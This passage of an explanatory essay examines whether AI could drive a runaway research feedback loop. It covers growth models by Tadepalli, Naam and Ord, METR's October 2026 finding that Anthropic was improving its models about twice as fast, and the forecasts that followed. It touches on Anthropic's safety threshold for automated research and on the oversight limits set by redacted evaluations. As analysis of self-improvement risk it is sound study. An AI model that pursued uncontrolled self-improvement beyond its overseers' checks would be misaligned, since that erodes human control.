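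How much the human tasks slow research depends on another elasticity, this one between tasks. Suppose people still have to do a tenth of the tasks, and AI labour on the rest is unlimited. If no task can make up for another, research speeds up at most tenfold, as in Thorstad's example of a process whose last tenth never gets faster. With Tadepalli's elasticity of 0.61, the limit is about 370-fold. Nobody has measured this elasticity for AI research, so Tadepalli took the value from an Epoch AI model of the economy.

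He calculated a version of r for each condition. For efficiency, he divided the growth of efficiency by the growth of research staff and got 1.07. For capability, he used METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that AI completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes a little under half of that growth to software. He estimated that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. The capability figure comes to 3.45, well above 1. But the 60 percent estimate depends on how quickly tasks become rarer as they get longer, and Tadepalli had only 15 tasks longer than four hours to judge that from.

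He then ran the calculation 200,000 times with different plausible inputs. Both conditions held in 49 percent of runs. Only the efficiency condition failed in 37 percent, only the capability condition failed in 7 percent, and both failed in the remaining 7 percent. He chose the input ranges to cover the published evidence, so he stresses that 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion.

His more useful result is that efficiency growth is the most informative input to measure. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 percent of runs. None of the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency growth led to an explosion, while 85 percent of the fastest fifth did. Learning the rate of efficiency growth would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24 percent for all the other inputs together.

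Tadepalli's model leaves out compute for experiments. AI can never do every task in it, and it represents an AI with better research judgement than any human as merely more efficient. He says the model isn't suited to a world in which AI has fully automated research.

### Naam's weaker loop

A month before Tadepalli's paper, Naam had come to a much more sceptical conclusion. He estimated that the loop must become five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If a self-sustaining loop is one where each gain leads to another of the same size, each gain in the present loop leads to another only a tenth to a fifth as large. A gain of 100 units would then lead to 10 to 20 more, then to between 1 and 4 more, and so on, for a total of 111 to 125. The loop would add to the progress that comes from people and chips, but it could not take over from them.

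Naam now bases his case on measurements and the rising cost of progress, rather than on a theoretical exponent as he did in 2014. He suspects that companies may need better AI just to maintain their present pace. He acknowledges that he could be wrong, notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and asks for better data.

Naam credits his chart of the loop's strength to a model from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a 2026 paper by nine economists. Two of them, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, are more cautious about the model than Naam is. In a note for METR (2026), they called their calibration "very loose" and a first draft. The strength of the loop depends mainly on how much a more capable AI speeds up the search for better algorithms, which is also the most uncertain number in the calibration. They listed many things that could make an acceleration fade,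 including shortages of data, compute and experiments, but they did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Why the models disagree

The apparent conflict between an r near 1 and a loop five to ten times too weak may arise partly because the two estimates describe different dates. Whitfill and Wu model the research workforce as the sum of human and AI labour. If AI supplies a tenth of that labour, a 10 percent gain in AI efficiency enlarges the workforce by only 1 percent, so the loop is a tenth as strong as it would be if AI did all the research. With an r of 1, the loop would reach the threshold only when human labour no longer contributed meaningfully to research. Naam intends his argument to cover fully autonomous research too, but the strength of today's loop is weaker evidence about that case.

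The other disagreements are about what to count. The table uses Tadepalli's method for the efficiency figure, changing one input at a time. All growth rates are from his paper, converted to doublings per year.

| Assumption | Efficiency doublings per year | Research input doublings per year | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency from the falling price of running openly available models | 1.69 | 1.24 | 1.36 |
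| Tadepalli's weighted average of four measures | 1.33 | 1.24 | 1.07 |
| The same average, with compute for experiments counted as an input | 1.33 | 1.66 | 0.80 |
| Only improvements that work equally well at any scale | 0.13 | 1.24 | 0.10 |

The second and third rows use the same record of progress. If human researchers achieved it by themselves, AI researchers could probably repeat it, and r is just above 1. If the human researchers also needed a growing supply of experiments, r is below 1. The last row is too pessimistic for the reason given earlier, but it shows that a tenfold shortfall is possible without changing the equation.

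None of this is evidence about the value of r in an automated laboratory, where every input would be outside its historical range. Tadepalli's baseline is so close to the threshold that lowering efficiency returns by about 6 percent, a smaller difference than anyone can measure, would change its result from an explosion to a fizzle.

### Why infinity requires ever shorter loops

All these equations treat improvement as continuous, with the AI using each small improvement immediately. But someone first has to train, test and deploy the new model. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord showed that this delay changes which kinds of growth are possible.

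If an AI system's ability grows continuously at a rate equal to the square of its current level, it rises from 1 to infinity in one unit of time. If the system instead improves in separate steps, each adding the square of its current ability, the series runs 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442. This is faster than exponential growth, but every value is finite. If each step takes the same time, only finitely many fit into any period, so however large the gains get, ability can't reach infinity in a finite time, as a singularity would require.

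Ord's theorem states that ability reaches infinity at a finite date if, and only if, two conditions hold:

1. The generation times, added together without end, come to a finite total.
2. The gains, added together without end, do not.

Ability passes every level by some date if and only if the turns take a finite total time and their gains have no finite total. If the turns take infinite total time, only finitely many happen before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. If the gains have a finite total, ability never rises by more than that total. If both conditions hold, infinitely many turns fit in before some date, and their gains together carry ability past every level.

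The table shows four loops that start with a generation time of twelve months.

| Length of the nth turn, in months | First four turns | Infinitely many turns finish |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | never |
| 12 ÷ n | 12, 6.0, 4.0, 3.0 | never |
| 12 ÷ n^1.01 | 12, 6.0, 4.0, 3.0 | after about 100 years |
| 12 ÷ 2^(n−1) | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 | after 2 years |

The second and third loops start out identical to one decimal place, but only the third can lead to a singularity. Ord concludes that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an ongoing explosion unless someone already knows the shape of the curve. A measure of intelligence that grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the one after would be growing faster than exponentially, but it would never reach infinity if that pattern continued.

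Generation times vary widely. Developing a successor to today's chip-making machines could take decades, designing a better pretraining run takes months, and an AI can rewrite its own supporting software in seconds. Ord expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes, because they affect only a small part of what makes an AI good at research.

Eth and Davidson are more optimistic about shortening the slow loops. If algorithms make training 30 times as efficient, a company could use a factor of ten to build a more powerful model and the remaining factor of three to cut a two-month run to about three weeks. They conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it. Ord agrees that repeated savings of this kind could in principle meet his condition, but thinks each loop will reach some minimum duration.

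### Phases and ceilings

A minimum generation time would still allow very fast growth. Suppose each generation doubles ability, and the first four take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, after which each takes the minimum of one month. Ability rises 16-fold in just under two years. After that it grows only exponentially, but by more than 4,000-fold a year.

Ord thinks an explosion could plausibly go through four phases. At first, ability grows exponentially at the pace of human research. As AI takes over, the work speeds up towards machine pace, so each generation takes less time to produce and growth is faster than exponential. Once that time can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate. Finally, ability levels off as it approaches a ceiling. A forecast that extends the curve from one phase would therefore be wrong about the next.

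Ord considers two possible ceilings besides the need for experiments and the limits of silicon chips, neural networks and training data. The first is resources. A mind that used a whole galaxy might be more intelligent than one that used a single star, but expanding beyond the solar system would take a very long time. The second is the AI that starts the process, which may have flaws that stop the process before it reaches any of the other limits.

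The height of the ceiling matters because discussions of an explosion often assume it would end in something close to perfect rationality. If it ends at one of the lower ceilings, the resulting system could be superhuman in many fields and still make mistakes, and explosions that start from different systems might end at different levels.

Growth to infinity can be harmless, depending on what is measured. As an AI makes fewer errors, its average time between failures rises, becoming infinite when its success rate reaches 100 percent. METR's time horizon, on which Tadepalli bases his capability figure, behaves somewhat like this. Ord notes that the time horizon could go to infinity while the AI still lacked creativity or the ability to learn on the job. He suggests that governments consider requiring AI companies to report their generation times instead, especially for pretraining and reinforcement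 learning.

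## 2025 to 2026: measuring whether AI research is speeding up

The models of self-improvement all depend on how much AI speeds up AI research, which evaluators and companies began to measure in 2025. A "speed-up" can mean that programmers finish coding tasks sooner, that researchers get more done across their whole job, or that AI itself improves faster, and the size of the speed-up can be very different for each.

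Suppose a researcher spends 20 hours of a 40-hour week writing code, and AI makes the coding ten times faster. The same work now takes 22 hours, so the researcher is about 1.8 times as productive. If research depends equally on labour and on compute for experiments, and that compute hasn't changed, better algorithms arrive about 1.35 times as fast (the square root of 1.8). Algorithms are estimated to improve threefold a year and training compute to grow fourfold, so algorithms contribute a little under half of the growth in effective compute. Making coding ten times faster therefore makes the models improve only about 15 percent faster.

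### Developers who misjudged their own speed

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a randomised trial for METR of how AI tools affect coding speed. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in mature software projects that they had worked on for five years on average, with AI tools randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. AI made the developers about 20 percent slower, though they thought it had made them about 20 percent faster.

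The trial covered a small group who already knew their code very well, and the tools are now long out of date. But it still shows that skilled people can be wrong even about whether AI is helping them, which makes later surveys of staff hard to trust.

METR started a larger experiment with newer tools in August 2025, but in February 2026 it judged the results unreliable. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explain that many developers refused to take part because they would have had to do some tasks without AI. Those who took part probably benefited less from AI than those who refused, so the data probably understate its effect. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who signed up. Some developers ran several AI agents at once, which made it unclear how long each task took.

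In a survey published that May, METR (2026) asked separately about speed and value. Someone who builds a chart in one hour instead of ten is ten times faster at that task, but the employer gains very little if the chart was never worth more than an hour's work.

### Eight times as much code

Anthropic's own figures show a much larger change. *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code the company merged, up from a few percent before February 2025. Anthropic warned that counting lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

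Thomas Kwa tried to work out what the eightfold figure means for research in a note for METR (2026), with which some colleagues disagreed. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that code and other work are equally important, and that AI hasn't made the other work any faster. Then

research output = √(code × other work)

and eight times as much code gives √8, or about 2.8 times as much research. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the answer falls to between 2.3 and 2.7.

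But each line of code may now be less useful than before. In the 2025 trial, developers who used AI wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task. Nate Rush, who helped run that trial, suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as long as necessary and that about half of it might have very little value. If so, Anthropic's engineers produced only about 2.7 times as much useful code, and Kwa's formula gives 1.6 times as much research.

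If other work were a strict bottleneck, with every line of code requiring a fixed amount of it, researchers who had spent half their time coding could at most have doubled their code output, even if coding became instantaneous. The eightfold figure exceeds that limit, so either extra code can partly replace other work, or a lot of the new code isn't needed.

Going from researchers to overall progress takes another step. Kwa used a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation:

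pace of research = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

If researchers become 2.8 times as productive while compute stays the same, research speeds up by a factor of about 1.8. Doubling the pace would require them to become 3.5 times as productive. In April 2026, Anthropic estimated that the overall speedup was well below twofold.

Anthropic also polled 130 research staff in March 2026. The median respondent reported producing four times as much with a model called Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat smaller. Redwood Research asked in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* what the exact question was and how long people had spent answering it. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already found that an earlier staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and the way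 it framed its questions.

Anthropic's tests of particular skills are easier to interpret. In one, the company regularly asks its models to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction and asked models to suggest what to do instead. Another copy of Claude, given the outcome of each session, rated the model's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64 percent for Mythos Preview. The improvement between models is informative, but the comparison with people isn't fair because Anthropic deliberately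 picked moments when the researchers had made mistakes.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most direct evidence on how fast models are improving comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR studied Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) recounts. METR saw scores for unreleased models but didn't try the models. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its AI.

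METR used Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to measure the company's progress. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval allows for errors in each model's score, but not for the choice of models or for different ways of measuring the difficulty of tasks. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR said the gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

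Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Their judgement relied partly on evidence that the public can't see. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it redacted most of what METR had found most informative. The redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, among other things. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check, but said the details could help other laboratories go faster.

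Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team had discussed a role at Anthropic and received a job offer, which they turned down. A colleague without that conflict of interest reviewed the work.

### One jump or a steeper line

Whether progress jumped once or settled into a faster pace matters as much as the size of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could show a single jump at Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after it. This is much less plausible once the unreleased models are included, because their scores kept rising quickly. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the data and found that they also fit a jump at Mythos followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. In that case, some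 of METR's 1.9 comes from one unusually good model.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It thinks that factors other than AI probably mattered a lot in late 2025, but guesses that AI accounted for about 80 percent of it by October 2026. Anthropic staff disagreed about how much AI contributed. One told METR that AI let people try ideas they would once have skipped because each took a day or two to program, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

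Anthropic may have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI, as nostalgebraist suspects. That would explain why Anthropic's progress sped up much more than the industry's as a whole. Epoch AI separately found that progress had accelerated on three of four public measures of AI ability, and attributed this to reasoning models. But neither explanation rules out METR's, since AI assistance could have helped Anthropic develop the new training methods.

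### Anthropic's threshold

The difference between "nearly twice" and "twice" matters in practice because of a safety policy that Anthropic adopted in July 2026. Under the policy, acceleration counts as dramatic if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause.

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was making its research much faster, but not yet twice as fast. In a private version, the company was less certain and called it plausible that the speedup was more than twofold. METR calculated that one of the report's indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have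 crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

In early November, Anthropic said in the securities filing for its planned stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concludes from METR's report that Anthropic seems to have crossed the threshold already.

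### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

A doubled pace also implies a much larger gain for researchers, Cotra argues. Her calculation has four steps, each with its own assumption:

1. Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast, mainly because of AI. This accepts METR's central estimate and its guess about the cause.
2. Progress comes from training compute and better algorithms. Since compute isn't growing any faster than before, algorithms must be improving by more than twice the old rate, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. She widens this to 2 to 3 because the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.
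3. Labour and compute for experiments matter about equally in finding better algorithms. Without extra compute, doubling the pace takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times.
4. Ideas get harder to find, and a year of faster progress has used up more of the easy ones. Keeping up the pace therefore takes still more labour now, perhaps ten times as much as without AI.

Tenfold labour here means that researchers do all their work ten times faster, not that there are ten times as many of them, who would get in one another's way. Cotra calls the figure very uncertain, but notes that it is close to what Anthropic's staff reported. In informal Slack polls in October, their average estimate was that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR regarded the polls as very loose evidence, and the 2025 trial gives good reason for caution.

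The result depends heavily on the first step. The table repeats steps 2 and 3 for different speed-ups, assuming that training compute grows fourfold a year and that algorithms previously added a threefold gain.

| Speed-up in overall progress | Speed-up in algorithms | Labour needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.9 times | 3.6 times |
| 2 times | 3.3 times | 11 times |
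| 3 times | 5.5 times | 30 times |

METR wouldn't have been surprised by either the top row or the bottom row, so its estimate of progress is uncertain by a little over a factor of two, and the corresponding estimate of labour by more than a factor of ten. At 1.4 times, the figure for all developers, researchers need only a modest gain.

The third step matters just as much. If algorithms are improving 2.5 times as fast, the estimate is about six times the labour when labour counts for half, less than four times when it counts for 70 percent, and about 21 times when it counts for 30 percent. The calculation also attributes the whole gain in algorithms to labour. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but if Anthropic also gave its researchers much more compute for experiments, they would have needed less help from AI to achieve the same gain.

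Cotra also suggests that the acceleration could compound, and that a naive extrapolation would bring superintelligence within a year. This is a much bigger claim than the tenfold estimate, and the fourth step weakens it, because the gain in labour must keep growing just to sustain the doubled pace.

### How far the evidence supports a loop

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) discusses what METR's findings mean for a feedback loop on fixed hardware. It divides the loop into three links: better models supply more research labour, more labour produces more research even if compute is scarce, and more research produces better models.

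Davidson now thinks the link from better models to labour is much stronger than he had believed, since two years' worth of progress on the index seems to have added a great deal of labour. He has changed his mind only slightly about how much scarce compute limits progress. The doubled pace counts against the extreme view that extra labour is almost useless without faster growth in compute. But compute could still cap progress at several times today's pace, and a twofold speed-up isn't enough to tell whether such a cap exists or how many new algorithms work only at larger scales.

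He raised his estimate of how strongly research leads to better models a little, because progress in late 2025 seems to have become easier for reasons other than AI. Overall, he now thinks an intelligence explosion is more likely, but that it "could still go either way".

Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This would be important evidence about compute, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of several bottlenecks.

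The index also measures mostly work with clear answers, so a doubled benchmark score doesn't necessarily mean doubled research ability. Benchmarks need tasks that someone can specify and grade, and scores on Anthropic's are increasingly close to the maximum. Research includes many decisions that nobody can grade for months, such as which large training run to start. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although staff described "signs of life". When Epoch AI tested models on its own real work, none met the standard it expects of employees.

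### What Claude finishes without correction

Anthropic has also published figures on how often Claude completes its staff's programming tasks without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, the success rate rose from 26 percent to 76 percent in the six months to May 2026. Another copy of Claude judged which sessions had succeeded.

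The time saved by using an AI agent can rise faster than the agent's success rate. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, and handing it to an agent and checking the result takes 20 minutes. At a success rate of 26 percent, the person saves about 27 minutes per task on average. At 76 percent, the person saves about 117 minutes, more than four times as much, although the success rate has not quite tripled.

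But the figures cover only tasks that people chose to give to agents. If staff learned over those six months which tasks suit AI, the success rate would have risen even with the same models. If they began giving agents more ambitious tasks, the rate understates the improvement. The rates also don't show how much sooner Anthropic's next model will arrive, because a training run takes just as long even when an agent monitors it perfectly.

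### Friction and swarms

In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in March 2026, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that AI self-improvement will become a runaway loop only if AI can keep producing better AI, each generation brings a larger improvement than the last, and the process doesn't lose efficiency. He thinks friction will undermine all three conditions, so progress will look in hindsight closer to a straight line than an exponential.

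One source of friction is that the research AI can automate is too narrow. An agent can run hundreds of experiments to lower a model's loss, but people won't necessarily find the resulting model more useful. Lambert says the best researchers make many ideas work together, which is a different skill from improving one number. He estimates that more than 90 percent of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in gaining the last 1 to 3 percent of performance without making the model worse at something else.

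This account describes real research better than a single benchmark does, but METR's result counts against its strongest version. The index combines many tests, and Anthropic's progress on it sped up, so friction hasn't cancelled the gains so far. Lambert might reply that these tests are still narrow. He also expected a year or more of rapid progress, so one fast year doesn't refute his forecast of a straight line.

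Companies could try to overcome friction by running more agents, though Naam doubts that this will add much. Ord estimates, as Clark reported, that ten agents are worth as much as one agent using three to five times as many tokens. The shortfall grows with each tenfold increase in agents. A hundred would be worth 9 to 25 times the tokens of one, and a million, if the relation held that far, between about 700 and 16,000 times.

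So most of a very large swarm's effort would be wasted, as Naam says. But a thousandfold gain from a million agents could still matter a lot to a company in a hurry, because the agents work at the same time. Ord had hoped for a lower figure, and Clark thinks swarms this effective may make an intelligence explosion more likely. In the growth models, the exponent for duplicated effort would be about 0.5 to 0.7. The models would then allow an explosion only if the rate at which ideas get harder to find is lower than that exponent, and a study of swarms can't measure that rate.

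### What people had predicted

METR's result came sooner than even many strong-AI proponents had expected. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that it implies a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone, five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*, which some of them helped write. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive forecast had put the probability of such a speed-up by November 2026 at under 4 percent. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Redwood Research had earlier forecast that AI might roughly double the speed of research engineering, which is only part of AI research, by early 2027.

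Lifland and his co-writers now all expect a superhuman AI researcher during 2027, meaning roughly an AI that a company would rather have than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. One of their simple methods gives a date by the end of 2027 even if progress gets no faster. Another, based on what staff say about their own productivity, gives mid-2028. Forecasters who were this surprised by the current state of AI have good reason to change their minds, but also to doubt their models. Their new dates rely heavily on the METR estimate, so a true speed-up of 1.3 would undo much of the change in their forecast.

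Among those who argue that AI progress faces limits, the result counts most against people who thought cheap research labour would hardly speed it up, because compute or experiments would hold it back. It counts less against Naam and Lambert, who both expected AI to improve quickly with help from earlier AI and denied only that the improvement would keep feeding on itself.

### Observations that would separate a step from a loop

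dprkay reads METR's chart as showing that Anthropic's index has recently risen by about 29 points a year. The table shows how the index would change if that pace fell back to its old level, stayed the same, or doubled again steadily over the following year.

| Pace of progress | Points gained after 6 months | Points gained after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Falls back to the old rate | 8 | 15 |
| Stays at the new rate | 15 | 29 |
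| Doubles again over the year | 17 | 42 |

After six months, a steady pace and a pace that is doubling would differ by only about three points. Two versions of what may be the same Anthropic model, released close together, differ by more than 1.6 points, so the spring of 2027 will probably be too early to tell which pace is right. After a year the gap would be 13 points, which should be visible if models haven't reached the benchmarks' maximum scores by then.

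Comparing labour gains with the pace of progress may be more informative than the index alone. Cotra reasons that the labour gained from AI has to keep rising just to hold progress at twice its old pace. If researchers become 20 or 30 times as productive and models still improve only twice as fast as they used to, Lambert's friction or scarce compute is limiting progress. If labour gains and the pace of progress both keep rising while compute grows no faster, the feedback loop is compounding. If labour gains stall but progress stays fast, something other than AI assistance must be responsible.

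Progress at rival companies could also help show whether AI labour caused Anthropic's acceleration. OpenAI and Google have capable agents too, so if it did, their models should soon improve faster as well, and METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers should rise. If Anthropic sped up only because it was late to adopt reinforcement learning, its rivals have already had that speed-up and wouldn't necessarily have another.

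To interpret any of these results, outsiders would need regular figures on how much compute is used in experiments. A company that gave its researchers far more chips and better agents at the same time could produce the same rising curve without a self-sustaining loop.
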